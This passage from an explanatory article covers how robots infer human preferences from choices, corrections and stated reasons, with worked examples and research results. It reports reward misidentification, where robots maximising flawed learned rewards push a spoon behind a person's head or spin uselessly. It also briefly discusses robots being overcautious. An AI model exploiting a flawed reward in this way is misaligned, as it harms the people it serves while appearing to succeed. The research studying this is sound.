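The robot can find c by looking for the point where the owner switches from carrying on to stopping. If q is always 0 or 1, that point could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data will locate it. If q varies, the robot can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after observing ln(2/δ) / (p · ε) decisions, where p measures how often q falls near c. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If values near c are a tenth as common, the robot needs about 740.

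The method can tolerate some kinds of irrationality. A hurried doctor, for example, might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The robot needs to observe about as many decisions as before if it knows which information the doctor uses, but more if it has to work that out. In the second case, the problem must also meet an extra mathematical condition. Laidlaw and Russell assume throughout that people minimise their average loss and that the robot knows how likely each outcome is given what the person saw. The first assumption fails if an owner overweights small risks, and the second fails if the robot cannot tell what the owner noticed.

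### People who are still learning

An owner with a new robot may not yet know which route they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a robot can infer from someone whose choices are still improving, and compares two models of such a person.

A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The robot can do nearly as well by copying the person's previous choice. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. But the robot may never learn how much better the best option is. An owner who takes Route B every morning from the start counts as a no-regret learner whether they subtract 2 points per second above the laptop or 20. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method the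 robot might use, there is some no-regret learner whose rewards it will keep getting wrong.

A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule at every stage, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. Because this person never stops making occasional mistakes, the robot can eventually infer all the differences between rewards from how often they choose each option. It can treat the observed frequencies as the person's final choice probabilities, and its average error shrinks to zero.

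Early experiments still bias the estimate for a while. Suppose Route B is 3 points better than Route A, and a careful owner picks routes at random for 20 mornings and then follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The expected frequencies imply a difference of 1.9 points after 100 mornings and 2.8 after 1,000. A real owner probably falls between the two models, since they are likely to make fewer mistakes with practice and so provide less of this information.

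### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

A robot's model of its owner will never be exactly right, and in the worst case, small errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the robot assumes only that a person's decisions are nearly optimal, it can't identify that person's preferences even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the owner who can stop the arm does so whenever q is at least 0.3. If their true c differs from 0.3 by d, using the wrong threshold raises their average loss per decision by only d²/2. If that increase can be as large as 0.005, about 5% of the average loss from deciding perfectly, c could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. At c = 0.2, a spill is 4 times as bad as a needless stop, and at c = 0.4 it is 1.5 times as bad. The robot could therefore misjudge the owner's priorities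 considerably even when the owner's mistakes do little harm.

Misjudging the kind of mistakes people make can do more damage. Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and a robot that assumed Boltzmann errors. The robot's inferences were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to keep its initial belief. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because they didn't plan far enough ahead to reach a larger one. The robot concluded that the distant reward could not be much better.

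Less drastic errors were often tolerable. When the robot assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it usually still did much better than with the Boltzmann rule. It also did better than with that rule when it confused planning only a few steps ahead with discounting the future too heavily, which are both forms of short-sightedness.

Lang and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for people with a partial view. If the comparisons leave no ambiguity and the robot's model of what the person believes is only slightly wrong, the error in the inferred rewards is at most a fixed multiple of the model's error, though that multiple can be large. Suppose an owner values Route A and Route B 3 points apart, but rates deliveries from photographs and has to guess which route the arm used. With clear photographs, the owner thinks Route A is 90% likely after seeing one kind of picture and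 10% likely after seeing the other, so their ratings of the two differ by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. A robot that assumes these beliefs are 95% and 5% divides 2.4 by 0.9 and infers that the routes differ by 2.7 points. With blurred photographs, the beliefs are 55% and 45%, so the ratings differ by 0.3 points. A robot that assumes 60% and 40% divides 0.3 by 0.2 and infers a difference of 1.5 points. The robot is wrong about each belief by 5 percentage points in both cases, but its estimate is 11% too low with clear photographs and 50% too low with blurred ones.

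Whether such an error matters also depends on what the robot does with the reward function it infers. Chan and colleagues measured how much probability the robot gave to the true reward function, while Shah and colleagues measured how well it could plan with the one it inferred. In that second test, a robot that used an exact planner and assumed people made no errors earned at least 96% of the best possible reward after learning from four of the five biased people who made no random errors, and 87.5% after learning from the fifth, who was short-sighted. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality often worked because people still ended up at the best square, which was most of what the robot needed to know. A robot learning from the coffee owner who overestimates the risk of a spill would not have this advantage, because the owner never takes the direct path that would suit them best.

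## Will preferences inferred in one setting predict choices in another?

A robot infers preferences so that it can act in settings where it has no data, such as a table that somebody has rearranged. But several reward functions usually fit the same choices, so the robot needs to identify which of its predictions depend on having inferred the right one.

### Which predictions survive a change

In the house with two doors, the owner gains 1 point for using door a. An altered reward function, in which they lose 3.5 points at door a and gain 5 in room 1, fits their behaviour equally well. The table shows how often the owner would use door a under each reward function.

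| Change to the house | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Using door a costs 2 more points | 27% | 27% |
| The reward for using door a halves | 62% | 94% |
| The rooms swap places | 73% | Under 0.1% |

The two reward functions differ by γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s), which cancels out of every choice in the original house. Adding a known penalty doesn't change this term, so it still cancels. Halving the reward for door a halves the part of the term in the door's reward but not the part in room 1's reward, so the term may no longer cancel. It may also fail to cancel if the rooms are swapped, because the learned reward still includes the value of h at the door's old destination.

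Economists call such predictions counterfactuals. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) give a general test for whether every reward function that fits the data predicts the same behaviour after a change. They prove that only three kinds of change to the rewards pass the test regardless of how actions move people between states: adding amounts known in advance, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same constant to all of them. Changes to where actions lead usually fail the test.

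Inferred preferences can also predict choices after an option is removed, if the remaining options lead where they did before. Suppose the hall has a third door, c, that leads to room 1 and is worth nothing in itself. The owner uses door a 58% of the time and the other two 21% each. If someone locks door a, both reward functions predict an even split between b and c. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the robot can make this prediction from its stand-in for the reward, the logarithm of each choice probability. It can also calculate that the lock lowers the owner's average reward by 0.58 points per visit, ignoring any reasons for choosing a door that the robot cannot see. The calculation fails if the doors lead somewhere new or the robot applies a different discount factor.

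Predicting choices after an option is added is harder. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the new option's reward has to be a weighted average of the existing options' rewards, and its consequences have to be the same mixture of theirs. A robot therefore can't predict how often the owner would use a new kind of door just from choices among the old ones.

### A subsidy that looks like a tax

A simulated example from Kalouptsidi and colleagues shows most clearly how large the errors can be. A firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while active, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers cannot infer all three amounts from the firm's choices, so they usually assume that one of them is zero. The table compares the truth with two such assumptions, both of which fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. The percentages are the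 firm's chance of entering when demand is low.

| | Truth | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entering now | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| After a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| After a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The true entry cost is 9, so cutting it by 10% is the same as a fixed subsidy of 0.9. All three models predict the same effect for the fixed subsidy, but not for the 10% cut. If the researcher assumes no scrap value, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the cut works like a small tax. Assuming no fixed cost instead makes the estimated entry cost very large, and the predicted effect of the cut is very large too.

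The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated what it costs farmers to switch land into and out of crops, once with a conventional assumption and once with land prices in its place. Both estimates gave the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, some in opposite directions. The researchers also used the land prices to reject the conventional assumption, which they could not have done from farmers' choices alone.

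The safe cases are harder for a household robot because it has to know how much a change matters on the owner's own scale, and nobody can tell it, for example, that a stiff hinge makes an outcome 2 points worse.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can make more predictions reliable. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed how demand fluctuated in the simulated market, all three models again made the same predictions, because the researchers knew how demand affected profits. A robot makes a similar assumption when it gives the laptop the same weight wherever the laptop stands. If the assumption is right, the robot can predict what the owner would choose after the objects on the table are rearranged.

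A prediction that is safe in principle may still need more data than anyone has. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies firms whose profits depend on what a rival does. A researcher can separate the rival's effect only if the rival behaves differently in different markets. If those differences are ten times smaller, the researcher needs roughly a hundred times as much data, or ten thousand times as much when the effect depends on two rivals jointly. In the paper's data on American and Southwest Airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of cases. Even for the most precisely measured effect of Southwest's presence, the range of plausible values was about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

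### Features that always appear together

Suppose the laptop has always stood on a red mat, so that every second spent above one is also spent above the other. The careful owner's choices show that a second above both takes 2 points off a route's score, but no number of these choices would show how much of that penalty comes from the laptop and how much from the mat. Now suppose someone takes the mat away. The owner would choose Route A over Route B only 5% of the time if the whole penalty came from the laptop, but 73% of the time if it all came from the mat.

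Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the assumptions needed to overcome this problem in language models. One is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. Perfectly correlated features break this assumption, and strongly correlated ones require a great deal of data. Another is that no unobserved factor affects both which options people see and which they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A robot that pooled data from many homes could be misled in a similar way, because people who leave laptops in the path of the coffee may be the ones who care least about their laptops.

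A reward function can pass an ordinary test and still have this fault. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. The researchers simulated a robot arm that reached for a target, a robot that fed a person with a spoon and a robot that scratched an itch on a person's arm. A neural network learned each reward from about 52,000 comparisons, which the researchers generated from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

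| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so it moved further back as it got closer to the mouth. The network rewarded the spoon for being further back rather than for being closer to the mouth. A robot that maximised this reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun.

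In every task, the learned reward function scored the robot trained on it higher than the successful robot, so poor training of the robots does not explain these results. The new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, so the correlations still held in them. They failed only when the robot searched for whatever scored highest and found behaviour that no comparison had covered.

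The true reward for reaching depended on the distance to the target and the size of the movements, but the network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. Removing these irrelevant inputs drastically improved the arm's behaviour. Throughout the experiments, the network's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of the arm's behaviour, and in some experiments accuracy rose while behaviour got worse.

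### Asking for the reason

An owner who picks the detour "because it stayed off the laptop" has told the robot what the choice alone could not. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a method called ReCouPLe around such statements. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction. A second network turns each trajectory into a list of the same length, φ, and the method splits φ into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder:

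φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The part of a trajectory along the reason and the remainder both contribute to its reward. Training pushes the network to explain the person's choice using the part along the reason. A strict version also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories to earn equal reward. A looser version only requires the difference in reward along the reason to be larger than the difference between the remainders.

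The first test used two cubes, and the robot had to handle the larger one. In some tasks the larger cube was always red during training, and in others it was always blue. The researchers then swapped the colours. In a second test, the network learned three tasks with 2,000 comparisons each and had to judge a fourth it had never seen.

Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe with three alternatives. One learned each task separately from comparisons, and another learned all the tasks together. The third also received the reasons, but only as an extra score to predict. The table shows how often each learned reward ranked the preferred trajectory higher. Guessing would give 50%. The ReCouPLe figures are for the strict version.

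| Test | One task, no reasons | All tasks, no reasons | Reasons as an extra score | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, colours swapped, two training tasks | 54% | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| Placing, colours swapped, two training tasks | 83% | 82% | 80% | 94% |
| Picking up, colours swapped, four training tasks, camera images | 17% | 53% | 81% | 96% |
| New task | – | 55% | 55% | 66% |

Hwang and colleagues report that the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions shifted, and that the resulting robot performed up to twice as well on new tasks. The result on the new task is more modest than that sounds, because the reward was still wrong on a third of the comparisons.

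Reasons were useful even when only a quarter of the comparisons had one, with accuracy of 78% on the first test in the table. Rewording the reason in 16 ways raised accuracy slightly. The looser version of the method did better than the strict one when the distractor was the background colour and the reasons varied between comparisons.

The experiments had no human participants. A program generated the preferences and the reasons, so every reason was relevant and truthful. A person may instead give a reason that sounds good, or mention only one of several. In the cube test, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, which made it possible to separate size from colour. The shared reason helped the network connect those tasks. If every large object a robot had seen were red, it might learn that "larger" means red, and the owner's explanation would not correct it.

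### When the robot lacks the right feature

Sometimes the robot has no feature for what matters to the owner. In an earlier example, the owner wanted the arm to avoid a sleeping dog, but the robot had features only for length and the laptop. Suppose the arm sets off along Route B and the owner pushes it onto the longer Route C. Neither a careful nor a hurried owner would prefer C, but a robot that has to choose between them will favour the careful one, who would choose C by mistake more often. The probability that the owner is careful therefore rises from 50% to 69%. After similar pushes on three mornings it reaches 92%, although the owner has said nothing about the laptop.

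Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and in a 2020 paper on demonstrations and physical corrections. A robot can limit the damage by treating β as unknown. Suppose it starts at even odds between β = 1 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that the robot's features do not explain the owner's choices at all. After three pushes from B to C, the probability of β = 0 is 92% and the probability that the owner is careful is only 53%, so the robot has correctly learned almost nothing about the laptop.

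The owner pushes the arm the same way every morning. Clumsiness can also produce a low β, but a clumsy owner would push the arm in various directions. When no candidate reward explains a consistent push, the robot has good reason to look for something its candidates leave out.

The owner can answer in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX, in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after each spoken or typed correction. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can make three kinds of edit:

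- **Add:** it writes code for a new feature, the distance to the laptop.
- **Generalise:** it widens that feature to cover other electronics, such as a phone.
- **Mask:** it removes features that do not matter for the task, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. Splitting the task this way is sensible because people can easily say what matters, but they can better convey how much it matters by demonstrating.

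The researchers tested FLEX in seven small navigation problems that each needed a different combination of edits. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. In longer simulated tasks with a robot arm, where the objects on the table changed between corrections, the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated because they collected irrelevant features.

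Twelve people then typed corrections for the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. The researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model would probably have seen similar preferences in its training data. The paper acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If an owner worries about a borrowed laptop but not about their own phone, the arm might avoid both. FLEX also ignores information about weights, so typing "stay even further away from the laptop" does not by itself increase the distance.

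### Reward models for many robots

Other researchers want one reward model that works for many robots and tasks, so that nobody has to build a list of features from scratch. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame.

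Earlier models of this kind learned only from progress labels. An expert's video is easy to label, since the frame halfway through counts as 50% complete, but a failure is hard to label because the robot might grasp a cup, drop it and grasp it again. Researchers therefore left most failures out of the training data. Liang and colleagues argue that this is a serious gap, because a robot in training fails constantly and the reward model has to score attempts unlike anything an expert would do. The spoon behind the head shows what happens when a reward model is trained without such attempts.

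Their solution is to train the model on comparisons as well. Nobody has to decide how complete a failed attempt was, only that it was worse than a success. They built the comparisons automatically in three ways:

- They paired better and worse attempts at the same task.
- They paired two videos of different tasks and gave the instruction for only one of them.
- They played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

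In new scenes at three institutions, the model's rankings of attempts matched the correct order 14% better on average than those of earlier models. The model was also 32% better, in relative terms, at distinguishing successes from poorer attempts. Robots that learned using the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative in each kind of application.

These comparisons contain no individual's preferences, so the model learns what counts as completing a task, which most people agree on, but not how a particular owner would like it done. If a robot carried the coffee over the laptop without spilling any, the model would probably score the delivery as a success. A household robot could use such a model to recognise that the coffee has arrived, but it would still have to learn from its owner whether to take the detour around the laptop.

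### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used 110 million trips to infer how people trade off the properties of a route, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust list traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery among those properties.

The main obstacle was computation, because inferring a reward function meant planning routes under many candidate functions on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. Finding only the single best route takes little computation but works poorly when travellers take other routes. Giving every route a probability, as the Boltzmann rule does, is more robust but takes much more computation. The researchers' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines the two methods, and its planning horizon sets the balance between computation and robustness. The researchers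 also compressed the map and divided it into regions that computers could process in parallel.

The improvement in the routes shows that inferred preferences can be useful on a global scale. Travellers' choices also include the variation that was missing with the laptop on its mat, because among so many roads, some short routes are hilly and others are flat.

This result is weaker evidence about choices in changed settings. Recommending routes on the present network mostly means predicting choices similar to ones travellers have already made. The model also has more than three parameters for every trip, so many different parameter values might fit about equally well, though each trip contains many decisions. A new bridge would change where roads lead, and reward functions that predicted the same choices before such a change can predict different ones after it.

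### Acting while several rewards still fit

A robot can act without knowing the one true reward function. It can keep all the candidates that fit the choices it has observed and check whether they disagree about its current decision. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, do this for economic predictions. When several models fit the data, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest values that any of those models predicts for behaviour or people's welfare.

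The owner's laptop has always stood on the mat. If somebody moves the mat with the laptop still on it, every candidate makes the same prediction, so the robot can go ahead. But if somebody takes the mat away, the predicted chance that the owner would choose Route A over Route B ranges from 5% to 73%. The range would be wider without the assumption that the owner doesn't enjoy seeing coffee pass over either object.

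The robot can then compare what it stands to lose:

| | All the cost belongs to the laptop | All the cost belongs to the mat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for Route A | −5 | −1 |
| Reward for Route B | −2 | −2 |
| Loss from taking A | 3 | 0 |
| Loss from taking B | 0 | 1 |

Route B is the cautious choice because the owner can lose at most 1 point by it, compared with 3 by Route A. If the robot considers the two cases equally likely, B is also better on average. A truthful answer from the owner would let the robot take the best route in either case, raising the average reward from −2 to −1.5. The robot should therefore ask if the interruption would lower the owner's reward by less than half a point, and otherwise take Route B. If a path only slightly longer than A avoided the laptop, the robot would risk so little by taking it that it would hardly ever need to ask.

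A cautious robot has to compare possible losses rather than rewards, because choices determine rewards only up to an added constant. The robot could add 10 points to every reward in the laptop column and fit the choices equally well. The lowest possible reward would then be −1 for Route A and −2 for Route B, so a robot that maximized the lowest possible reward would switch to A, even though the losses in the table would stay the same.

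A robot can also be too cautious. A table may hold twenty objects that the owner might care about, and a robot that avoided all of them might never deliver the coffee. It needs some idea of which of them the owner plausibly cares about, which it could get from earlier choices, a language model or the owner.

Agreement among the candidate preferences is reassuring only if one of them is close to the owner's true preferences. None was close for the robot that had no feature for the dog. If the owner has pushed the arm away from the route that scores best under the candidates, and none of them explains the push, the robot should ask the owner even though the candidates agree.
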